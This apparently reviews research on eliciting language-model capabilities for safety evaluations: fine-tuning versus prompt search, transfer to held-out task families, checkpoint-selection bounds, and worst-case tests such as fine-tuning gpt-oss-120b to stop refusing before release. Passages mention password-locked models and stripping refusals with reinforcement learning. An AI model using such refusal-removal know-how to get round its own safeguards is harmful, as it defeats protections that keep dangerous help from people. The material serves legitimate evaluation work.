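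The measured changes in features support the theory only loosely. In the linear model, features don't change at all for inputs perpendicular to the training data. On one animal dataset, they changed almost as much for unfamiliar images (0.0167 on average) as for familiar ones (0.0188). Training the output layer first cut both changes to about 0.001.

Another difference from this setup is that a tester who fine-tunes a language model normally keeps its existing output layer, which already suits its features. This kind of distortion is therefore probably milder in elicitation, leaving less for the remedy to fix.

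### New subjects and changed rules

Gains carry over best when training changes something that the familiar and unfamiliar tasks share. For example, Vasudeva and colleagues' small transformer learned to retrieve facts from bare pairs after fine-tuning on half of its subjects. It also succeeded on bare pairs when the fine-tuning examples had one to five filler tokens between subject and attribute, so the skill transferred to a new format as well as to new subjects. Performance on the other subjects improved as more subjects were included in the fine-tuning data. Transfer between subjects in password-locked models is consistent with this.

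*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. Researchers have since disputed whether supervised fine-tuning can cope with such changes. In one task, an 11-billion-weight Llama model learned to navigate city streets from written descriptions using compass directions such as "northeast", and was tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". Supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of correct steps under the new rule from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. In a card game where the model had to combine four numbers to make 24, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Test accuracy fell from 11.5% to 3.4% with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning.

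Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and traced much of it to training prompts that never varied. They trained models on the box-pushing game Sokoban, always calling the moves up, down, left and right. When the prompt renamed the moves as numbers, success dropped from 98% to zero. But the same model succeeded 93% of the time when the prompt asked for numbers and the scoring program still expected the old words. It could still play the game but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that named the moves.

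They then tried training with randomly chosen names for the moves, training with written reasoning, and both. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. All training used a small grid with one box.

| Training | Same task | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Answers, varied names | 91 | 89 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
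| Written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| Written reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Varying the names solved the problem of changed instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles. Those needed written reasoning, and even the best model solved only 40% of the hardest ones. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that handles one kind of mismatch will handle another. The supervised results are also somewhat inflated, because the written reasoning came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same game, and because Lin and colleagues used the altered tasks to choose the best checkpoint of each run, which a tester without such tasks couldn't do.

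Later comparisons also suggest that the training conditions matter more than the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve kinds of task outside maths. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. Supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning when it used the same number of attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones. It did better still when 10% of the attempts came from a larger model. They found that larger datasets contained more of the rarely used solution methods, and that these methods helped on the new tasks.

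Most of the examples in that mixture came from the model trained with reinforcement learning, so using it doesn't let a tester avoid reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent failures to generalise may also be failures to answer in the expected format. One fine-tuned model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and random guessing would score far higher.

Stopping training too early can also hide transfer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on long reasoning traces for maths problems and found that its scores on several other benchmarks first fell, then recovered and passed their starting level. For the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on graduate-level science questions, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%.

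Good reasoning in the examples mattered more than a close match in subject. Training the same model on traces from a toy arithmetic game raised its science score from 44.1% to 53.0% and its coding score from 37.5% to 43.8%. Training it on NuminaMath, a set of real maths problems with poorer solutions, lowered those scores to 38.4% and 20.4%. Weaker models gained little from long traces or got worse. They tended to copy the length of the traces but not the useful habits in them, such as checking and backtracking.

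Reinforcement learning may still have an advantage over supervised fine-tuning when both reach the same score on the training problems. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared them at about 60% accuracy on those problems and measured the gain on altered versions. When the same problems appeared in a different story, the normalised gain was 13.6% for reinforcement learning and 3.0% for supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions. Putting worked examples in the prompt gave 48.6%, but the examples seem to have matched the test problems closely, so they probably supplied much of the method.

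### Training with examples in the prompt

Some testers fine-tune a model with worked examples in its prompt so that it can still use such examples afterwards. How they choose the examples affects where this works. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Contrast Matters*, using translation, database queries and turning requests into formal commands.

When the examples in the training prompts were random, the model learned to ignore them. Its translations hardly improved when the test prompt included a sentence very similar to the one it had to translate. On such prompts it did worse than a model fine-tuned without examples, which did worse than the original model. When the training examples were always the most similar ones available, the model used similar examples well but was usually weaker when the test prompt had none. It was also more likely to copy an answer from the prompt,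 relevant or not.

Training on a mix of random and similar examples worked best. Some training prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones, so the model had to learn which examples were worth using. The results on very similar examples matter for testers because they show that a model fine-tuned without examples can do worse than the original model when the prompt includes a closely related example.

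### From short tasks to long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school maths problems so that each answer fed into the next problem. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of chains of two. We might expect 69% (0.83²) from its accuracy on single problems, but after getting the first problem right, it solved the second only about 42% of the time. Carrying an intermediate result forward seems to be a separate skill, and training on single problems barely improved it.

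| Reinforcement learning on | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Chains of gradually increasing length, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

Training only on chains of five problems failed because the model rarely succeeded, so it had little to learn from. Increasing the length gradually worked much better, and some of the gain carried over to chains longer than any in training. This gradual training also doubled the score on AIME 2024, though only from 5.1% to 10.5%. A tester who has only short problems can build such a curriculum without any new answers, as long as the problems can be chained.

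Performance drops similarly on agent tasks. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, had Qwen models carry out sequences of operations on tables. At each step, the model saw all the tables produced so far and chose between two suggested operations. A 1.7-billion-weight model trained on four-step tasks completed all 20 four-step tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. Separate copies trained on the longer tasks completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 17 of the sixteen-step tasks.

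The small model trained on four-step tasks already had most of the ability it seemed to lack. It completed 18 out of 20 sixteen-step tasks when the prompt showed only the contents of the tables needed for the next step. With the same change, an 8-billion-weight model with no training on these tasks went from 0 to 16. The shorter prompt also hints at which tables matter, which makes the task somewhat easier. Even so, a tester who fine-tuned the small model on short tasks and measured it on long ones with the full prompt would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't do them.

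Performance also depended on presentation in the opposite direction. In all three training runs, models trained on sixteen-step tasks with the shorter prompt completed all 50 test tasks with that prompt, but none when the prompt showed every table. The tasks and the correct actions were the same in both cases.

Agents that train on short episodes may also learn to stop too soon. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports that web agents trained with a limit of five steps often stopped early in tests that allowed many more. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, found the same with Qwen3-8B. They trained it on another model's command-line work, cutting off each demonstration after a fixed number of tokens, and gave it eight attempts at each test task.

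| Demonstration length kept (thousand tokens) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Short demonstrations contained no examples of recovering from late errors, and a model trained on the longest ones tended to keep working longer than necessary. Dang and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Longer demonstrations reduce the bias from leaving out the later stages, but those stages vary so much that a fixed number of demonstrations covers them poorly. Training on short sections first, then only on the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability, raised the number of successes at the longest setting from 110 to 126.

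Training on short tasks can still prepare a model for longer ones. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-weight model to fix software bugs in single answers, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of an agent working over many turns. With about 100 demonstrations, it matched the original Qwen model fine-tuned on about 5,000. Before any demonstrations, however, the version trained with reinforcement learning on single answers did worse as an agent than the version without that step, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the single-answer format. The preparation also included about 150 billion tokens of software text, far more than an evaluator would normally use.

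Together, these results suggest that a tester shouldn't rely on short training tasks alone, but that adding a modest number of long examples may be enough to make the short training effective. The long examples may not need to match the evaluation's subject. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports that training a 27-billion-weight model on long command-line tasks also raised its scores by 11.7 points on office automation and by 2.6 to 11.3 points on three customer-service tests.

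### Holding out whole task families

Randomly dividing tasks into training and test sets can't detect any of these failures, because both sets contain the same kinds of task. To measure transfer, a tester has to hold out a whole task family, meaning all the tasks that share a subject, a range of lengths or a form of interaction.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) shows how much the choice of family matters. It trained vision-language models on board games with standard and inverse rules. Models trained under one rule did well on new examples with that rule but got worse under the other. Training on Reversi and noughts and crosses under both rules improved performance on two unseen games, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes. Holding out only single positions would have shown only the first of these three results.

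A tester can put a number on transfer by comparing two fine-tuned copies of the model. Let S_F be the average score on a held-out family F, θ₀ the original weights, θ_other the weights after training on the other families, and θ_F the weights after training on F itself:

$$T_F = \frac{S_F(\theta_{\text{other}}) - S_F(\theta_0)}{S_F(\theta_F) - S_F(\theta_0)}$$

A value of T near 1 means that training on the other families worked as well as training on F. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, where the small model started at zero on the longer tasks, T is 5/20 = 25% for eight steps and 0/17 = 0% for sixteen. The tester needs many training examples for F to measure θ_F, so F has to be a safe or common task that stands in for the dangerous one. Measuring S_F during training also helps, because *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents' scores on unseen environments fell during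 reinforcement learning while their scores on the training tasks kept rising.

In a test of transfer, the number of task families matters more than the number of tasks in each. Suppose transfer fails for one family in five. A tester who holds out five independent families, one at a time, has about a 33% chance of seeing no failure (0.8⁵), even with thousands of tasks in each. Getting that chance below 5% takes 14 families, and each one needs its own training run.

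The held-out families should also differ from the training tasks at least as much as the dangerous task does. Good transfer from chemistry to biology is little evidence about transfer from ten-minute puzzles to a week-long intrusion. If no safe task lasts a week, the tester can train on ten-minute tasks and measure T on tasks of one hour, four hours and a day. If T falls steadily with length, the tester should not treat a low score on the week-long task as an upper bound.

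## Starting fine-tuning from the best prompt

A tester who fine-tunes a model still has to choose a prompt, because every training example must present the task in some format. In *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, Chapman (2024) found that a poor format can limit a model's performance even after fine-tuning.

### The chess experiment

Chapman asked GPT-3.5, a chat model from OpenAI, for the next move at random points in about 6,800 chess games. Some prompts gave the game so far in one block of standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3". Others presented the same moves as a chat in which the user and the model took turns naming one move at a time. Chapman mainly measured how often the model answered with an illegal move.

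Before training, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25% with small changes to the instructions, excluding prompts that often produced something other than a move. Repeating the task after the game helped a lot, while adding examples of correctly written moves hurt.

Chapman then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each prompt, using the best of several candidate moves as the training target. The five copies trained on whole games played very similar moves despite their different instructions. The copies trained move by move formed a second group, which made clearly more illegal moves. They agreed with the trained whole-game copies less often than the untrained model did when it saw whole games. Their legal moves were also worse, but less clearly so, partly because that comparison left out every position where any of the compared models had moved illegally.

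The result is surprising because, if the network already contains the machinery for choosing a good move, fine-tuning only has to pass the position to that machinery, which should be easy from any readable format. All the trained copies should then reach about the same level.

The experiment shows that a model fine-tuned with one format could score higher if fine-tuned with another. It doesn't directly test whether fine-tuning beats prompting, because it compares fine-tuned models with each other.

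Two replies under the post disputed how general the result is. The first came from a researcher who had worked on the password-locked models. He thought more training might close the gap, and would have been surprised if it took a huge amount. He asked how many examples, learning rates and repeat runs Chapman had tried, and suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a very small adapter. He pointed out that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a vast number of games in exactly this notation, so chess may be an unusual case. The post now has the narrower title he asked for.

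The second reply argued that small changes to a fine-tuning setup, including but not limited to the prompt format, often matter a great deal, so no single run should count as an upper bound. It defended the weaker claim that trying very hard at fine-tuning brings out abilities more efficiently than trying very hard at prompting. The chess result is compatible with this claim, since someone trying very hard would train with more than one format.

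There is also some evidence that chat models can play much better with the right prompt. A related OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting made illegal moves at most about 0.25% of the time, less often than any of Chapman's trained copies. Willison (2024) describes a later experiment in which the blogger Dynomight used prompting to get GPT-4o, a newer chat model, to play almost as well as that text-continuing model. The two most useful changes were adding three examples and having the model repeat the whole game before giving its move.

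### The procedure

If the starting format can limit the final score, the obvious remedy is to search for a good prompt first, then train with it.

1. Set aside two groups of examples, one for choosing between versions of the model and one for the final measurement. Use the rest for prompt search and training.
2. Search for the best prompt with the original weights, varying the layout of the input as well as the wording of the instructions.
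3. Put that prompt in every training example, and keep it there whenever the model is tested.
4. Attach a LoRA adapter, which changes nothing until training begins, so step 0 is the original model with the best prompt.
5. Train, and save a copy of the adapter (a checkpoint) at regular intervals.
6. Score every checkpoint, including step 0, on the examples set aside for choosing, and keep the best.
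7. Measure the chosen checkpoint on the final group.

Keeping the prompt in place after training matters because the weights adapt to it. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model while repeatedly updating its prompts, then tested the weights and prompts separately on the harder version of HoVer. Replacing the new prompt with the original one cut the trained weights' score by nearly half, from 21.2% to 11.6%. The original weights scored 10.6% with the new prompt.

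Including step 0 lets the tester fall back on the prompted model if training makes it worse. Under the exact version of the dominance argument, the best candidate is at least as good as the prompted model, because the prompted model is one of the candidates. But the tester has to pick the best candidate using a limited number of examples, and can pick wrongly.

### How much a wrong choice can cost

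Suppose there are K candidates, including step 0, and n held-out examples with scores between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate's measured score Ŝ is within ε of its true score S, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Let c be the candidate with the highest measured score and b the one that is truly best. Then

$$S(c) \;\ge\; \hat S(c) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat S(b) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; S(b) - 2\varepsilon$$

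The middle step holds because c has the highest measured score. The chosen candidate is therefore within 2ε of the best one. For 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, 2ε is about 16 percentage points with 500 examples and 5 points with 5,000. With 50 examples it is 52 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

Adding candidates raises the margin only slightly. Five training runs with 20 candidates each make K = 100, which raises the margin at 500 examples from 16 points to 18. A tester can therefore try several learning rates or prompt formats and choose among all the results. The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the evaluation's distribution, and that neither the prompt search nor the training used them.

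A loss of 16 points is the worst case, and a paired comparison usually gives a much better estimate. The tester scores step 0 and a checkpoint on the same examples and looks only at those where they differ. If training fixes a share f of the examples and breaks a share g, the gain is f − g and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f + g - (f - g)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a checkpoint fixes 45 of 500 answers and breaks 15. The gain is 6 points, with a standard error of 1.5. If each model were instead tested on its own 500 questions, with accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points, and a 6-point gain could easily be luck.

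Giummarra and colleagues used paired tests in this way to compare prompts for DeepSeek on MATH-500. The 5.6-point gain from GEPA's prompt would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the prompts were equally good (p = 0.0047). A hand-written prompt gained 2.0 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). They caution that a test of one finished prompt doesn't show whether another run of the search would do as well.

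The tester can also stay at step 0 unless a checkpoint is clearly better. With 19 trained checkpoints, requiring a gain of about 2.8 standard errors keeps the total risk of moving to a checkpoint that is no better than step 0 to about 5%. This uses the normal approximation, which is reasonable for 500 examples. The checkpoint with the 6-point gain would pass, because the required gain is 2.8 × 1.5 = 4.2 points. Under this rule, the final model is very unlikely to be worse than the prompted one.

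The rule rejects some real improvements. That is acceptable for someone who wants a reliable model, but a developer checking for a dangerous ability is more worried about scoring the model too low. The developer could instead take the highest measured score and add ε, which is about 8 points for 20 candidates and 500 examples. With 95% confidence, no candidate's true score is above that total, though untried prompts and weights could still score higher.

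### Which exceptions the procedure repairs

The procedure helps most when successful attempts are rare, because a better prompt can produce the successes that reinforcement learning needs. When there are too few demonstrations, a failed run does less harm because the tester can fall back on step 0. But a tester with few training examples usually has few held-out examples too, which weakens the guarantee when it would be most useful.

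Starting from the best prompt only partly fixes the problem with answer-only training. If the model stops reasoning and its score falls, the tester will keep step 0. But if the score rises even though the model stops reasoning, as Qwen3-8B's did on chemistry, the tester will choose that checkpoint and may miss a larger gain. Fixing this requires changing the training target.

Whether comparing checkpoints reveals forgetting or the effects of narrow training depends on what is in the held-out set. A checkpoint that has become worse at calling tools will score below step 0 only if some of the held-out tasks require tools. If the tester uses short security puzzles both to train and to choose between checkpoints, the guarantee covers only short puzzles. Including even a few long exercises in the held-out set could reveal a large drop in performance on them, though 20 or 30 would miss a small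 one.

The procedure can't make up for a prompt that nobody found. A tester who had tried only move-by-move formats in chess would have started from the best of those and could have ended up with the weaker group of models. The guarantee is relative to the prompts and checkpoints that the tester tried, so it gives a lower bound on the final score but no upper bound.

### Early tests of the combination

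Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, were among the first to combine prompt search and weight search, in a method called BetterTogether. Their prompt search had the model attempt some problems, kept those attempts that ended in a correct answer, and tried different sets of them as worked examples in the prompt. Their weight search trained a LoRA adapter on correct attempts. They tested three models on HotpotQA, GSM8K and Iris, a task of identifying an iris flower's species from four measurements.

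Some combination of the two searches gave the best score in seven of the nine cases, but that count takes the best of three different orders, so it is weaker evidence for any one of them. Searching for a prompt and then training, the order proposed here, beat the prompt alone in only three cases. On Iris it did far worse, with accuracy falling from 57.3% to 30.7% for Mistral 7B, from 56.7% to 26.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 79.3% to 44.0% for Llama 3 8B.

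One likely reason is that Soylu and colleagues replaced the optimised prompt with a plain one in the training examples, so fine-tuning didn't adapt the weights to the prompt that had produced the data. Iris also had only 50 training examples. Whatever the cause, a tester who kept step 0 as a candidate would probably have avoided these losses, because 50 held-out examples are usually enough to show a drop of 27 to 35 points.

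Llama 2's result on Iris also shows that a better prompt can make training possible. The model scored 0% with the plain prompt, which left too few correct attempts to train on. It did produce correct attempts with the better prompt, but training on them lowered its score.

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, followed the proposed order more closely. They first searched for a prompt with MIPROv2, which chooses both instructions and worked examples, and then kept the best prompt fixed while training a rank-16 LoRA adapter with GRPO. The tasks were classifying bank customers' questions, getting outside help without revealing private details, and finding evidence for claims in HoVer. Each score is an average of three runs.

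| Task and model | Neither | Prompt only | Weights only | Prompt, then weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Bank questions, Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| Private details, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| Private details, Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| HoVer, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
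| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Training after the prompt search beat the prompt alone in all six cases, by 3.4 points on average. It beat training from the plain prompt in four cases, tied in one and lost in one. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which reached 5.6 points for one entry. The clearest case is Llama on HoVer, where training added less than one point when it started from the plain prompt and about five when it started from the better one. Ziems and colleagues suggest that the better prompt produced more good attempts to learn from at the start of training.

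Prompt search also took much less processor time. It took 1.4 hours on one graphics processor on average, while reinforcement learning took 18.7 hours on two, or about 27 times as much. Running the prompt search first therefore adds little to the total.

### When a better start makes no difference

Two other studies found that the advantage of a better prompt can disappear during training. Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA once on the original Qwen3-8B, then trained the model with reinforcement learning, keeping the best prompt fixed. The CodeIO task is to predict a program's output.

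| Method | CodeIO | HoVer, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| Original model, best prompt | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning from the plain prompt | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the best prompt | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Alternating prompt search and reinforcement learning | 43.7 | 22.9 |

The better prompt raised the score by about 7.5 points before training but gave no advantage afterwards. A larger prompt search didn't change this. On HoVer, when the first stage used as many evaluations as the alternating method used in total, the score after 300 steps was 18.5%, compared with 18.7% for the ordinary search. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the model eventually learns from training what the prompt would have provided.

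In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with medical conversations. They trained Qwen2.5 models to ask patients useful questions and to stop once they had enough information. Before training, thirty rounds of automatic prompt search raised the average reward on 100 examples from 2.69 to 3.07. Some of that gain may have been luck, because the search chose the prompt using those same examples. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-weight model scored 3.214 with the new prompt and 3.272 with the original, hand-written one. The 32-billion-weight model scored 3.166 with the new prompt and 3.145 with the original. Wei and colleagues suggest that the task was narrow enough that the original prompt already worked well, and that the larger model may be less sensitive to small changes in wording.

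These results are consistent with those of Ziems and colleagues if a good prompt mainly helps training get started. Ziems and colleagues trained on about 36,000 rollouts (750 steps of 48), while Tiwari and colleagues made their CodeIO comparison after about 280,000 (1,100 steps of 256). Wei and colleagues gave partial credit for relevant but imprecise questions, so their models had some reward to learn from with either prompt. Training from a plain prompt can catch up with training from a good one given a large budget and a reasonable success rate, but it may not if the budget is small or the success rate is very low.

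Tiwari and colleagues also tested a task at which the original model almost never succeeded, finding a path between two points in a star-shaped graph. With reinforcement learning alone, the success rate stayed near zero for about 250 steps. When they alternated it with prompt search, the model began to succeed after about 50 steps, mainly because error messages about failed paths helped GEPA write better prompts. A tester who used reinforcement learning alone and stopped at 200 steps would have missed the ability.

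In the chess experiment, fine-tuning also largely removed the differences between instructions, but not the difference between whole games and single moves. Tiwari and colleagues and Wei and colleagues searched over instructions, whose content a model can learn from the training signal. The layout of the input may be harder to compensate for, although one experiment on one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

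### Searching again as the weights change

The alternating method did best in the table, by 2.2 points on CodeIO and 3.2 on HoVer. It ran GEPA every six training steps on the current weights and trained with several good prompts at once. Searching less often reduced accuracy on CodeIO, from 42.8% with a search every six steps to 39.9% with one every 48. But frequent searching used 41.6% of all rollouts, compared with 6.0% for the least frequent.

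Part of the benefit seems to come from matching the prompt to the weights. In a separate test on 221 HoVer problems, the model trained with the alternating method scored 21.2% with its own prompt but 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the original model. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 16.4%, and a prompt search after training raised its score to 19.3%. With so few problems, the remaining gap of about two points between the methods could be chance, so ordinary reinforcement learning followed by a second prompt search may give much of the benefit with less compute.

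In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the search to the whole harness, the program that controls the model's tools, the information it sees and when it stops. They alternated between training small Qwen3.5 models and searching over harnesses.

| Method | Answering questions with a search tool | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Training first, then one long harness search | 43.0 | 15.6 |
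| Alternating, main schedule | 48.3 | 24.8 |
| Alternating, shorter training phases | 50.1 | 28.3 |

These figures are probably too high, because Kim and colleagues reported the best point of each run on the test set itself, and the maths test had only the 60 problems of two AIME competitions. Their maths result still shows why the order can matter. Harness search on the original model reached only 0.4%, because nearly every answer ran out of space before it finished. The same kind of search began to help after a little training had shortened the answers. A tester who searched for a prompt only once, on the original weights, could therefore start fine-tuning from a poor prompt because the model could not yet use a better one.

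Two failures in the same experiments show why the held-out set needs to be large. In the maths run with the shortest phases, the search accepted a harness that had scored well by chance, the model adapted to it, and training became unstable. A much longer search, of 60 rounds, kept improving its score on the 256 problems used for selection but gained only 0.2 points on the test.

Other methods combine prompt search and fine-tuning more tightly. *P^2O* (2026) alternates between improving prompts and training the model, and adds the prompts only for problems where ordinary attempts provide little to learn from. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) trains one system to generate both a prompt and a change to the weights.

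Searching over more than the instructions may be worth the extra effort. Kim and colleagues' method scored 4 to 13 points lower across question answering, maths and chess puzzles when it could only rewrite prompts than when it could also change the rest of the harness.

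## How evaluators use both searches

An evaluator has to decide which upper bound to estimate before choosing between prompt search and weight search. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could do with a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model might do on unexpected inputs.

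A developer can bound what attackers could do with a model by hiring a red team to play their part. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. If the contractors are more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists and still can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. To judge this bound, evaluators mostly compare the two groups' skill, time and access. For example, a red team that only writes prompts can't stand in for attackers who would fine-tune the model.

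A red team is less useful for unexpected inputs, because no team can try them all. The evaluator instead tries to build a version of the model that does the dangerous task at least as well as the real one would in the worst case. Fine-tuning may produce such a version, so it can be worth doing even if users will never be able to change the weights.

### How access changes the bound

Users with text access can only search over prompts and the tools around the model. If the fine-tuned model scores below the danger threshold, the dominance claim implies that these users can't reach the threshold. If the fine-tuned model scores above the threshold but the best prompt scores below it, the evaluator has to work out whether training brought out an ability the model already had, which a user might find by chance, or taught it a new one.

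A fine-tuning service lets customers upload training examples and use the resulting model without seeing its weights. The provider can screen the examples, limit the amount of training and close accounts. To bound what customers could do, an evaluator should train for at least as long as the service allows, on data that a determined customer could collect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment.

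People who hold the weights, including anyone who steals them, can train the model as much as they can afford and try new methods as they appear. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a substitute for the entire machine learning research community. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if necessary. After releasing the weights, the developer may still find a problem by repeating the tests, but can't take the weights back.

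### A worst-case test of an open model

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing requests, then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

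For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a mixture of public, in-house and synthetic data to train the model to use a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, but it stayed below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though some of the training data targeted that skill. They attribute most of the gain to removing refusals and to the browser. An evaluator might therefore have seen much of that gain by prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model, one trained to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and giving it a browser.

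For cybersecurity, the evaluators trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles of high-school, college or unrated difficulty. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop and kept professional-level puzzles for the final test. The model's score on those puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, where it had to chain many steps together, it scored 0% before and after training unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts didn't help, and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps gained at most four points.

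Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general agent skills. So task-specific fine-tuning may add little to a model whose developer has already done a lot of reinforcement learning. But this result is weak evidence about the best the model could do, because the training puzzles were mostly easier than the test. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their dataset was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that more elaborate software around the model might have raised its score.

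Repeated attempts could matter more. Based on the trend in the results, an attacker would need an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but much less so for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either area. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also relied on a comparison with other open models when it decided to release the model. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those other models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The comparison probably underestimates them, because Wallace and colleagues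 had not fine-tuned them.

### What developers do with closed models

The *Preparedness Framework* matches the elicitation effort to the expected attacker. OpenAI says it tests every model with the highest-capability settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and manages its work). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the framework calls for additional elicitation, with fine-tuning as an example. It treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because elicitation methods keep improving.

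OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra using prompting and scaffolds where relevant. The safety document published with the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warns that more prompting or fine-tuning could bring out more capabilities. Its descriptions of the main biology tests mention tools, labelled data and a helpful-only version of the model, but no training on the tasks. To allow for refusals, OpenAI also calculated what Astra would have scored if every refusal had counted as a correct answer.

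| Biology test | Threshold for concern | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Mistakes in published lab procedures | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

On the practical-knowledge test, the adjustment raises Astra's score by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions, from well below the threshold to well above it. The adjustment takes little work and limits how much refusals can make evaluators underestimate the model. It doesn't account for wrong answers that a better prompt or more training would have corrected.

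OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry but not as "Critical", a more severe level that includes helping experts create new kinds of threat. On two of the tests for that level, with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.60, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and 0.35, and the standard version scored 0.42 and 0.40. Refusals evidently didn't keep Astra below the thresholds. Fine-tuning on these tasks would have been a stronger test of the conclusion that Astra is not Critical.

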